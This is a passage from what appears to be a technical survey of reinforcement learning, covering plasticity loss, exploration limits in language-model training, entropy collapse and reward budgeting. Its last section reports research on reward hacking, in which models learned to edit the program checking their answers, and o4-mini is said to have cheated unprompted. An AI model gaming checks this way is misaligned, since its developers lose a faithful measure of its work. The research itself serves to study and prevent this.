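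- *Smaller steps.* PPO kept its own shrinking σ, but its learning rate shrank in proportion to σ². The collapse disappeared, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

Shrinking action noise affects both the agent's data and its network. As σ falls, the agent tries nearly the same action every time, so its experience contains little evidence about alternatives. The loss surface also gets sharper, so a learning rate that used to be safe can wreck the network. The second experiment partly separates these effects. Smaller steps prevented the collapse but didn't restore the agent's ability to adapt. This fits a shortage of varied data, but the learning rate at σ = 0.1 is also a hundredth of what it would be at σ = 1, so the agent may have learned too slowly.

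Grieco and colleagues claim that σ, which sets how random the policy's actions are, alone fully explains why many of the remedies work. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, since it comes from one simulated body and one algorithm, and Dohare and colleagues' image classifiers lost plasticity even though they have no σ. Grieco and colleagues' results do cast doubt on comparisons between remedies in PPO. When they removed the noise from the trained policies, continual backpropagation earned 20% less reward than the weight penalty alone, reversing the ranking that Dohare and colleagues had reported. The derivation applies to Gaussian policies, so it doesn't directly cover language models, where the corresponding loss of randomness is entropy collapse.

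### New data in an old buffer

Agents with a replay buffer face a different difficulty, because each new episode is a smaller share of their data than the last. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised agent that keeps every episode and fits its network completely to the buffer before collecting another. When episode k arrives, the network is already at a minimum of the loss on the earlier episodes, so they contribute no gradient. The new episode does, but it makes up only 1/k of the data, so the gradient is 1/k of what it would be if the network trained on that episode alone.

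The full formula has a second term, which comes from changes in the bootstrapped targets and need not shrink. Wu and colleagues remove it by considering the last step of an episode, where the target includes no later estimate. Real agents also don't fit their buffers completely, and most discard their oldest data, which stops the share of new data from shrinking. The theorem therefore identifies one source of weak gradients but doesn't show that gradients must fade in practice. This source also differs from damage to the network, because the old network could learn from the new episode if that episode appeared more often in the batches. The problem resembles the badly weighted data in Kumar and colleagues' work.

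Wu and colleagues' remedy, *sample weight decay*, makes old transitions less likely to appear in a batch by reducing each transition's sampling weight linearly with age, down to a minimum. On a simulated humanoid learning to run, this raised performance by 17.3% to 30.1% at replay ratios of 1, 2 and 5, with the largest gain at 5. A reversed version that favoured old transitions did worse than uniform sampling and had weaker gradients. The best results came from combining sample weight decay with Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the network's weights slightly and adds small random changes, so the two methods seem to address different problems.

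Overfitting to early data should do more harm when those data are noisy. Random errors in a robot's sensors average out over many samples, but only if early samples don't influence the network more than later ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested this with SAC on three control tasks, adding noise to the agents' observations or actions and training five agents per setting for a million steps. Resets improved results at every noise level, and under observation noise their advantage grew as the noise increased. The researchers didn't verify that overfitting to noisy early samples was the reason.

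Plasticity fell most at the start of training, before the first reset, and fell less after each later reset. On the task where a four-legged body has to run, most of the agents that did no better than random play had lost nearly all their plasticity. The worst failures, however, occurred when the critic's values diverged, as in Hussing and colleagues' experiments. Higher measured plasticity also didn't always go with better performance. On the easiest task, where a two-legged body has to run, noise made the networks more plastic on average, but the more plastic agents did slightly worse.

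### Damaged networks and persistent habits

Most experiments on plasticity, like the priming experiments, show that the network is damaged, not that the agent keeps its early behaviour. Often the agent loses that behaviour too. The ant under constant friction had learned to walk by 3 million steps but could no longer walk at 20 million. When Lyle and colleagues changed the labels, the network first became less confident in its old answers, and the damage happened as it unlearned them. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment with 100 classes, accuracy on a class didn't depend on when it had been introduced, so the networks that lost plasticity did not favour what they had learned first.

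Early training can leave a lasting effect on a network. An agent's training data change while its policy is still changing. In *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained through such a period can generalise worse afterwards, even once the data have settled. Their remedy is to periodically train a freshly initialised network to imitate the current policy, a process called *distillation*, and then continue training with the new network. The new network learns from a policy that is already fairly good, so it sees less change than the old one did.

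Distillation trains a new network to imitate the agent's existing policy. If the new network generalises better than the old one, that points to a fault in the old network's internal representation. A bad habit would have been copied along with the rest of the behaviour, at least in the situations where the new network learned to imitate the old policy.

The robot arm is the best example of an agent that keeps its old behaviour although its network can still learn. Grieco and colleagues trained the arm to reach target positions and then locked its first joint, so that it had to find new movements. Agents that continued training with a weak entropy bonus, or none, adapted poorly, probably because they tried little besides their old movements. Resetting σ to 1, without changing the network's weights, let the agent solve the new task within 100 rounds of training. Across 50 targets on a real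 arm, the agent with the reset averaged 0.045, on a scale where a perfect reach scores 0.1, and the best of the others averaged −0.009. Grieco and colleagues ran 30 seeds in simulation but tested only one policy per method on the real arm. Raising σ also flattens the loss surface, so the faster learning may have come from safer updates as well as more varied movements.

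## How the starting policy limits what is found

Grieco and colleagues' robot arm adapted poorly to its locked joint, probably because it kept trying its old movements. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more inherited behaviour, because pretraining on text has already given every possible answer a probability. Training soon makes a correct answer more common if the model already gives it fairly often, but a very rare one may never turn up.

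### Answers that never turn up

Many recent experiments on language models use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm often used where a program can check the answer. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, say eight, and each earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σᵣ is the standard deviation of its rewards. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The update multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by that answer's advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem have no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement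 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. They point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones most likely to produce such groups.

Algorithms that compare rewards with a fixed baseline make wrong answers less likely. But the probability a wrong answer loses goes to the other answers roughly in proportion to their current probabilities, so a very rare correct answer gains almost nothing.

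Suppose a model gives a correct answer to some problem with probability 1 in 10,000, and training returns to that problem 100 times with eight answers each time. The chance that at least one of the 800 answers is correct is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{800}\approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. In the other 92% of runs, training never sees a correct answer to this problem. One success may also be too few, because the single update it produces has to raise the probability enough for another success to follow.

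This calculation holds the probability fixed, but learning on other prompts can change it, because the same weights produce the answers to every problem. Suppose the solution takes ten steps. If the model gets each step right 40% of the time, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the whole solution right. If practice on easier problems that use the same steps raises each step to 60%, that chance rises to 1 in 165, and 800 samples will contain at least one success in 99% of runs. Shared weights can also lower the probability, as in Schaul and colleagues' bandit, where improving at one task made the agent worse at another.

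Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the *reverse KL divergence*. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and starting probabilities. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a short proof shows that with a penalty of weight α the best policy is

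$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

where π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward of answer y. With α = 0.1, the odds of the correct answer in the example rise by a factor of about 22,000, which takes its probability to 69%. With α = 0.2, they rise by a factor of 148, which takes it only to 1.5%. An answer whose starting probability is zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the limit comes from the weight of the penalty and the number of samples.

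The formula gives the policy that the penalised objective favours, which training may never reach. Foster and colleagues proved in 2025 a lower bound on the cost of finding it. As Yuan and Xie (2026) state it in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, the number of samples needed is at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{C,\; e^{R/\alpha}\big\},$$

where C is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, and R is the highest possible reward. In the example with α = 0.1, C is about 6,900 and the exponential is about 22,000, so the bound is of the order of 7,000 samples. This is a worst case, and it leaves room for faster learning where other problems teach the missing steps.

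### Go and Minecraft

Two well-known systems show that a starting policy learned from people can be unnecessary for one task and essential for another.

DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs imitated human games before they improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, started from random play and knew only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also started from human games. The programs differed in other ways too, such as in their use of hand-made descriptions of the board, so the matches don't prove that human games had held the earlier ones back. But DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. The self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals'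 moves but became the stronger player within a day of training.

A random starting policy works well in Go because every game that a program plays against itself has a winner, so even the first games provide a useful reward. It works poorly in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, because making a diamond pickaxe takes a long sequence of steps and random play rarely gets past the first few.

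In 2022 OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent with a method called Video PreTraining (VPT). The agent first learned to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video, using key presses and mouse movements that a second network had inferred from the footage. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent trained with the same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

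Language models are in much the same position as the Minecraft agent, since random strings of tokens don't solve mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets these models do anything their pretrained policy couldn't already do.

### Pass@k

The dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the expected score for that problem is

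$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which is the same calculation as the one for the 800 training samples.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose the base model, the one that training starts from, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. But its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solved both problems within 256 tries.

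Any claim that the base model "could already" solve a problem depends on k, the number of attempts it is given. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Suppose training raises the probability of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. At k = 256, the base model solves the problem only 2.5% of the time, so the ability looks new. At k = 100,000, the base model almost always solves it, so the ability looks as if it was already there. Yue and colleagues used values of k up to 1,024, which are computationally practical, and argue that success within that range shows a real ability.

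### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already had some instruction training.

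The model's range narrowed further as training went on. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, as expected from the sampling arithmetic, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

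With hundreds of tries, a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models could still solve. The base model had solved 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the base model's score, though the AIME check covered very few problems.

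The trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. This supports the view that training concentrates on solutions the base model could already produce, but the measurement covered only two problems.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, obtained much of the gain in single-try accuracy without training. Their method, *power sampling*, draws answers with probability proportional to p(y)⁴, where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer y. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random point in the text, rewrites what follows, and keeps either the old or the new version based on their probabilities, without checking whether the answer is correct.

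| Single-try accuracy | Base model | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Training used problems like those in MATH500, where both trained Qwen models scored slightly higher than power sampling. Power sampling scored higher on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The Phi results are only weak evidence about training in general, because training hardly improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

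Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. With many tries on MATH500, it matched the base model, while the GRPO model's score levelled off lower. So the base model already gives good answers higher probability, and much of GRPO's single-try improvement came from strengthening that preference.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that reinforcement learning seemed to have made solvable. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, and got right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

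| Tries (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 tries, and on average it solved nearly a quarter of them on the first. Comparing one attempt before training with one after is therefore a poor test of what training has added. But these problems were easy for a mathematics model, so the result is weaker evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

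Du and colleagues also found that part of the measured gain came from formatting rather than mathematics. In a second small model, they identified internal features that training had strengthened, most of them related to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. They then added these features to the base model's activations and measured its strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it appears in a particular wrapper. It rose from 5% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy measured without the wrapper requirement changed much less, so the base model had often produced the right answer in a form that the checking program could not read.

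### Evidence of new abilities

The best-known opposing claim comes from *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), *ProRL* found that reinforcement learning can discover solutions that the base model lacks entirely, if training runs long enough and the reasoning tasks are new.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) cites another group's statistically significant gain in pass@k on LiveCodeBench v6, a collection of recent programming problems. That group concluded that base models had probably been guessing. Yue and colleagues had found the base model ahead at large k on an earlier version of the benchmark, and they argued that a guess almost never passes a full set of program tests. The two results may differ because of the models and training as well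 as the problems.

Du and colleagues saw a modest gain in reasoning from longer training. When they resumed training from an apparent plateau for another 2,000 steps, accuracy scored without regard to the wrapper rose from 30% to 40.8%. The layout had changed earlier, mostly within 50 steps.

Deng and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty for much of the limit. They replaced it with the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's. This penalises the model for dropping answers it used to give, but puts little restraint on new ones. They also loosened the penalty where rewards were low. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, then gave it 1,024 tries at each problem of AIME 2025. It solved 47.9% of the problems that the base model had never solved, compared with 16.6% for a model trained with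 the usual penalty. Over the whole test, the base model solved 64.6%, the model with the usual penalty 65.7%, and theirs 71.4%.

These figures are noisy because they come from so few problems. A simpler version of the method solved 80% of the whole test but only 22% of the problems the base model had missed.

Testing only on problems that the base model failed also favours the trained model. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 tries in a row. The problem then counts as unsolved, but the same model would have a 64% chance of solving it in another 1,024 tries. We should therefore expect some "new" solutions even if training has changed nothing.

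Cai and colleagues' results allow a rough correction for this. They repeated three steps, three times over:

1. Sample the model 256 times on each training problem to find out which ones it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. Choose 20 problems near the limit of its ability, have a teacher model write solutions to them, and train on these by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, keeping enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

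Across five base models and three mathematics tests, 538 problems went unsolved within 256 tries. After this curriculum, the models solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. Repeating the test on an unchanged model would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net fall of 188 is a better measure of improvement than the 226 newly solved problems. This is still a substantial gain, and average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points.

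Ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by only −0.5 points, but this average hides large differences between starting models. The scores on MATH500 show them:

| Pass@256 on MATH500 | Base model | Ordinary RL | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
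| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The same kind of training widened one starting model's range and narrowed another's by 18 points, so it is hard to conclude from a few models whether reinforcement learning generally expands or shrinks ability.

The curriculum's gain shows that a few dozen outside examples, together with a suitable choice of problems, can raise a limit that ordinary training left unchanged. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone found the new solutions, because a teacher wrote some of them and the comparison included no model that received the teacher's solutions without the GRPO that followed.

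Yuan and Xie suggest that part of the limit comes from how the problem is presented to the model. A language model normally sees its whole history of moves, so two histories that lead to the same position look different to it. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, giving one the history and the other a compact description of the current position. On Sokoban, the version given the history scored 2.5% and the version given the position scored 76.1%. On Futoshiki, the scores were 0.2% and 75%. When the model is given the position, what it learns from a success there applies to every history that leads to it. This works for puzzles with a well-defined position, which mathematical arguments seldom have.

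### Headroom and the edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial language model has seen in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to the model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore pretrained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it requires, and included only problems with 2 to 10 operations in the pretraining data. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

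They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems of the same difficulty as in pretraining, training on any of the four ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported. On harder problems, training with 11–14 operations always raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve.

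Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when two conditions are met. Pretraining must have left *headroom*, meaning it hasn't already covered the task heavily. The training problems must also lie at the model's *edge of competence*, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The model learns nothing new from problems that are too easy, and it gets no update from problems so hard that every answer in a group is wrong.

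The result for problems with 15 to 20 operations illustrates how practice on other prompts can help a model find answers it almost never found before. The model received no rewards for these problems, but it became better at combining steps on slightly shorter ones, and that skill carried over. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the selection as the model improves, because problems that used to be too hard will become difficult but solvable.

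This reconciles much of the evidence, since standard mathematics tests resemble material that pretraining covers well, while many reports of large gains use artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers. However, the models in the controlled experiments were very small, and every problem used the same few arithmetic operations. In a real subject, a harder problem may require an idea that no easier problem contains.

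### Exploitation first, exploration later

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reconciliation, in which the answer depends on how long training lasts. It derives a rule for GRPO that also holds for softmax bandits: the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability.

In the first stage, which Yao and colleagues call exploitation, fairly good tokens become more probable, while the probability of a rare but better token hardly changes and may even fall. The range of problems the model can solve may shrink at this stage. Later, the fairly good token is so probable that it can gain little more. When the model then samples the rare better token, that token has the larger advantage, so its probability rises and the other's falls. Measured by pass@k, the range has expanded once the probability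 of a correct choice rises above about 1/k.

On this account, Yue and colleagues observed the first stage and *ProRL* reached the second. The mathematics describes a single choice of token and averages over all possible samples. Even with such averages, Mei and colleagues' three-armed bandit took thousands of updates to leave its second-best arm, and a real run must also happen to sample the better token, which becomes less likely during the first stage. Longer training therefore expands a model's range only if the better choice stays common enough to turn up. (Entropy collapse can end exploration before that happens.)

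Yao and colleagues address this by using only the negative part of the update, which makes worse-than-average answers less likely but never directly strengthens successful ones. In their tests, this kept most of the base model's diversity and still achieved competitive performance gains.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Supervised training can teach a model solutions it would almost never write on its own, because the examples come from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues compared a mathematics model with a version trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The imitating version solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k), unlike the version given only reinforcement learning.

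A small amount of pretraining can be enough for reinforcement learning to build on if it covers the right basic skills. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems set in one context, such as animals in a zoo, with a small share of two-operation problems from a second context. They then used reinforcement learning on both contexts equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems in that context, although it had seen only the simplest ones in pretraining. The largest improvement in pass@128 was 60 points.

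They also tested *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on problems like those that reinforcement learning will use. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. In this setting, it was therefore better to start reinforcement learning later and first use some of the computation to make correct solutions common enough to sample.

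## Narrowing and amplification in language-model training

Mid-training made correct solutions common enough for reinforcement learning to find. Each update then makes the rewarded answers more likely, so later answers resemble them more closely and fewer of the later successes are of a new kind.

Suppose a model can start a geometry problem with algebra or with a diagram, and at first uses each half the time. Then 99% of groups of eight answers contain both approaches. If algebra succeeds slightly more often early on, the updates make the model use it more. Once the model draws a diagram only 5% of the time, 34% of groups contain one, and at 1% only 8% do. By then the model hardly practises with diagrams, so it can't discover that they would have worked better on harder problems.

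Researchers track this narrowing with *token entropy*. If the model gives token a the probability π(a | s) after the text s, the entropy at that point is

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens, 0.20 for a 95/5 split, and zero when one token has all the probability. Training logs show the average over all the tokens the model writes. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall in this average that ends most exploration. Some fall is healthy, because a model that has learned to solve a problem should be less uncertain about it.

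### Performance bought with entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy and performance:

$$R = b - a\,e^{H}.$$

R is the model's score, H is its average token entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the runs. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy, so on this account a run stops improving when it has no entropy left. Equal drops in entropy also raise the score by less as training goes on. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it about 1.6 times as much as a fall from 0.1 to zero.

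Entropy falls fastest when updates raise the probability of tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues therefore proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrain updates on those tokens.

A good fit doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, that Cui and colleagues' curves average 11 runs. They found the same pattern in their own average over 12 runs, but entropy followed quite different paths under individual training methods.

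Jia and colleagues then raised entropy directly. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in three runs, one of which used plain GRPO throughout. The other two added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one in the loss and one in the reward, then switched to plain GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither run ended with a higher score. After the switch, both drifted back towards the plain run, at first lagging behind it.

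Preserving entropy early in a run didn't lead to a better result later. The experiment had only one run per setting, and it doesn't show what would happen with a permanent entropy bonus or one that starts when progress stalls.

### Reward budgeting

Jia and colleagues look instead at how hard the training objective pushes good and bad answers apart. They start from the previous section's formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty, writing the penalty's weight as β, and call that policy the *implicit target policy*. For two answers with rewards r⁺ and r⁻, the target multiplies the odds of the better one by e^κ, where

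$$\kappa=\frac{r^{+}-r^{-}}{\beta}$$

is the *sharpness factor*. With β = 0.001 and rewards of 1 and 0, κ is 1,000, and the odds grow by a factor with 435 digits. No real update goes that far. But a target like this leaves almost no probability for wrong answers, some of which contain useful steps of reasoning.

A uniformly gentler push does not solve the problem. In three runs with κ set to 5,000, 2,000 and 200, the sharper settings plateaued earlier, but the gentler ones learned more slowly and finished lower.

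Reward budgeting makes the push toward correct answers depend on how often the model already succeeds. Each problem has a total reward of 1, which the correct answers in its group share equally. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets the whole reward, and if seven are, each gets a seventh. The method then subtracts the group's average reward to get each answer's advantage, and skips groups in which every answer scored the same. The table gives the difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

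| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1 | 0.14 |

GRPO pushes correct and incorrect answers apart as strongly on problems the model nearly always solves as on problems it rarely solves. The model has little left to learn from the easy problems, so there the push mostly makes its correct answers more uniform.

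For rewards of 0 or 1, Jia and colleagues derived the objective that reward budgeting follows on average. If p is the chance that the model solves a problem, the objective for groups of eight is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{7}\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{m}.$$

Each numerator is the expected pass@m, so reward budgeting gives the model credit for solving a problem occasionally as well as for solving it reliably. A small increase in p counts 4.7 times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, whereas the two count equally under the ordinary expected reward. The derivation assumes independent answers from the current policy and ignores the limits that practical algorithms put on each update.

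Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to six algorithms on Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model, and tested each version on four mathematics benchmarks and one physics benchmark. The average score rose in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 to 6.7 points, and 57 of the 60 individual results improved. Single results are weak evidence because the benchmarks are small (ten points on AIME 2024 is three problems) and each setting had one training run. But chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

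Entropy generally fell further with reward budgeting than without it, even as the scores rose. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which modify DAPO to preserve entropy, both had lower average scores than DAPO on Qwen3-8B. On the Llama model, KL-Cov scored slightly higher than DAPO and Clip-Cov slightly lower.

A better final score therefore doesn't require high entropy, at least on these tasks. The same starting model, trained on the same problems, finished higher under a different update rule, so the model and the data alone don't fix the plateau. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't prove the changed push caused the gains. The penalty for moving away from the starting model mattered much less. Removing it from GRPO changed the average score by only 0.4 points.

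### Rolling back a collapsed run

A developer can also wait for a collapse and then undo it. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and examining images, using tools for up to 75 rounds per question. In such long tasks, an early decision about which person or source to investigate determines what evidence the agent can find later, so a small loss of randomness in each decision can remove most of the variety among whole trajectories.

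Some fall in entropy is normal, so Tai and colleagues check whether, over a window of recent updates, entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while the average score for correct answers has barely changed. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the procedure restores the weights and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate cut from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

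In their main run, they rolled back to step 20. The resumed branch recovered its entropy, moved away from the reference model more slowly, and by step 25 had a higher validation score than the original branch. This suggests that the plateau was not the limit of what the model could learn. But there was only one branch of each kind, and the two differed in entropy bonus, learning rate and random draws, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Rollback also restores the old weights along with the old behaviour, so the recovery fits the data route and the network route equally well.

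The result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' entropy test. They ended their bonus after the first half of training, while Tai and colleagues introduced theirs when collapse occurred and kept it on.

To avoid wasting early experience, Tai and colleagues also raised the limit on tool use in stages, from 25 rounds per question to 50 and then 75, because a weak agent mostly uses extra rounds to extend a search that has already gone wrong. In a run that allowed 75 from the start, validation scores were no better at first than with 25, and later declined.

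### Hard tasks in small groups

Narrowing is worst where successes are rare to begin with. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that this explains why other researchers had found the hardest training tasks harmful and removed them. With a success rate of p and n independent attempts, the chance that a group mixes successes and failures, as GRPO requires, is

$$1-p^{\,n}-(1-p)^{n}.$$

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of eight attempts and 81% in a group of 32. The model therefore learns nothing about the task from about two in three groups of eight. When a small group contains a single success, that lucky trajectory dominates the update. According to the paper, larger groups turn such tasks from harmful to the most valuable in the set.

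The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 5% of the time. Interactive environments offer a limited number of tasks, so training has to repeat them. Late in a run, most groups contain only successes, and the few groups that still provide a signal come from a policy whose entropy is shrinking. The paper's second remedy is a light KL penalty combined with strictly on-policy updates.

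With both remedies, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more than 50 points on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday applications. It reached 86.9 on the normal test set and, in February 2026, the top of the public leaderboard. Its only training signal was whether it had completed each task. The score reflects the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

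Scaling up is not enough for tasks that the model almost never solves. If each attempt has a 0.0001 probability of success, the model needs about 16,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of succeeding even once.

### When the rewarded answer is an exploit

Larger groups of answers are more likely to include rare ones that earn a reward, whether or not the designer intended them to. *Reward exploitation*, often called reward hacking, means collecting the reward without doing the task, for example by interfering with the program that checks the answer. An exploit gains probability in the same way as a correct solution, because the update depends only on the reward.

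An exploit also has an advantage over honest attempts. Suppose the model solves a type of puzzle 40% of the time when it tries, and has an exploit that always works. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of 0.4 and the exploit earns 1, so the updates favour the exploit even though the model can solve many of the puzzles.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which this can be measured exactly. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and a program that checks its answer. It can edit both the puzzle and the program. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. The researchers separately test whether the model solved the original puzzle, and never show it the result.

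They first trained eight instruction-tuned models directly on the puzzles with GRPO. Two of them, both from the Qwen2.5 family, learned to exploit the check. The other six improved at the puzzles, although the same loophole was available.

The next experiment added a stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated, unprompted, so about 190 of the solutions they kept (1.2%) were exploits. The six models that had so far resisted first trained by imitation on this set, then went through the same reinforcement learning.

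The models began reinforcement learning with an exploit rate close to zero. The rate then climbed steeply in the worst affected models, with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reaching 80 to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final test. Some models stopped producing correct solutions that they had been capable of before. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%, so the same contaminated examples affected the models differently.

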